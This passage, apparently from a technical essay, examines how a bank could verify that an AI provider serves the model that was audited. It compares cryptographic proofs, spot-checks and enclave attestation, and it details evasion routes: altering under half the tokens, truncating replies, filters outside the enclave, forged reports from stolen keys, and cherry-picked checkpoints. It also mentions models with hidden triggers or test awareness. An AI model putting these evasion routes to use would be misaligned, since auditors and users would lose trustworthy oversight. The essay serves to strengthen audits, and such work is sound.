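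An overhead of 50 times is too high for proving the answer to every customer's question, but it is acceptable for an audit. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving all 400 answers about loans would cost about $26 and take just over ten hours on one graphics chip. At about 135 MiB each, the proofs are too large to attach to every message, but an audit firm could store them.

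Sable is not suitable for secret weights, however, because each of its proofs reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and its proofs are only about 19 MB.

### Proving something slightly different from the service

These proofs require whole-number arithmetic, but commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors depend on details such as the order in which a chip adds them. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and FlashProve's does so 93.2% or 90.6% of the time, depending on the text.

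Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the proof then covers a model the provider does not serve. The provider could fix this by serving the whole-number version. Solberg wrote software that does this, and it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed version when handling 32 requests at a time. The bank would then need the audit to cover the whole-number version too.

FlashProve's proofs also don't cover every part of the response. By default, a proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. A stricter option checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion. Neither option checks random sampling or detects when the provider has cut a reply short. If the assistant wrote "You may qualify, but the rate will be high", a customer could receive only the first three words with a valid proof.

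Other systems save time by checking random parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) used this approach on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in one run. Song applies it to the provider's ordinary floating-point service. As with canaries, the chance of catching the provider depends on the number of checks and on how much of the calculation is wrong.

By default, Song's system guarantees detection only when at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens break the rules. This is enough to catch a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but the provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, so the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a provider could change "likely" to "unlikely" in a long answer about a loan. Song explicitly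 excludes such small changes from the guarantee, but they are enough for a provider to pass a fairness audit that it would otherwise narrowly fail.

### What attestation leaves out

An enclave signs the whole response, so a customer who checked the signature would detect that altered word. But enclaves, mathematical proofs and the statistical identity tests do not show that the model is safe. Bicakci adds that an enclave can prove a biased model applied flawed rules consistently.

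Attestation also covers only what the enclave measures. Suppose the weights run inside it, but a filter on an ordinary server rewrites the answers before they reach the bank. The report about the weights would be true, but the bank would receive answers from a system that no auditor had tested. If the bank's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, a filter outside can neither read nor alter the text. The provider then has to move its filters and routing inside, where each update changes the measurement. Providers may resist this because blocking a new attack sometimes requires updating a filter within hours.

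### Attacks on the hardware

The signed report is also only as trustworthy as the chip. Schnabl and colleagues list earlier attacks that read an enclave's secrets from its encrypted memory, interrupted it at harmful moments or gave it wrong information about where its data was stored. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and users can then reject reports from machines without those updates.

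In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that are harder to fix. Each required physical access to the server, to place a device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, which cost about $50, defeated protections in Intel and AMD processors that used an older type of memory. WireTap observed encrypted memory traffic to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. TEE.fail extended the attack to servers with current memory, including those using Intel's TDX, and the researchers used forged reports to undermine the protections on NVIDIA's graphics chips. The last two cost roughly $1,000 or less.

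A provider with a stolen signing key could run a different model and sign false reports that the audited one was loaded. The bank's software would accept these reports until the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the key.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access to the memory. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 also puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, according to noze. This is reasonable when a large cloud company's customer is worried about hackers or a curious administrator, because guards and cameras protect the building. It is less reassuring in an audit, because the company being audited may own the building. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model, operated the cloud and verified the reports. The trial used Intel's TDX with an H100, the kind of combination that TEE.fail targeted. Nothing suggests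 that Google tampered with the machine, but the evaluators could not have ruled it out from the hardware alone.

Running the enclave in a data centre that the provider does not control would be safer. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, which makes forgery harder but theft easier. If each of two types of chip has an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of being able to forge both reports, but an almost 10% chance of being able to steal the weights or questions from at least one chip.

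### A full chain for the bank

With these tools, the bank's audit could go as follows. In February, the provider fixes the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and sampling settings, and signs a list of their hashes, which a standards body keeps. In March, the audit firm runs its 400 loan enquiries in an enclave at an independent data centre and finds that the assistant's rate of encouraging applications is 1 percentage point higher for men than for women. A public registry records the result with the hashes. From April, the bank's software requests a fresh report before each session and connects only if every hash matches the certificate.

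The provider can no longer sell a different checkpoint, answer the auditor through a special filter or quietly update the model, unless it can forge the hardware's signature. The bank gets this assurance without seeing the weights, and the provider does not see the audit questions.

The process would not detect a hidden trigger or a model that recognises when it is being tested. The signature authenticates the 1-point gap, but the gap is still imprecise because the sample is small.

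The provider might also audit 20 checkpoints and publish only the best result. Whoever hosts an enclave can always switch it off and could block an unwelcome report from reaching the registry. The registry should record the start of every audit so that a missing result is visible.

The bank's own actions could also mean that the audit no longer covers the assistant it uses. If the bank fine-tunes the assistant on its own correspondence, the weights get a new hash and the certificate no longer applies. The bank's system prompt can change how the assistant treats women even if every hash from the provider matches. When an urgent update in June stops the assistant from connecting, someone at the bank will be tempted to turn the check off until the new audit is ready.

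The bank can partly protect itself against forged hardware reports. If the provider agreed, the enclave could release a few hundred signed answers to harmless questions during the audit, which would give the bank a trustworthy reference for its weekly statistical identity tests. A provider that had forged the report would then also have to make its substitute model's answers resemble those of the audited model.
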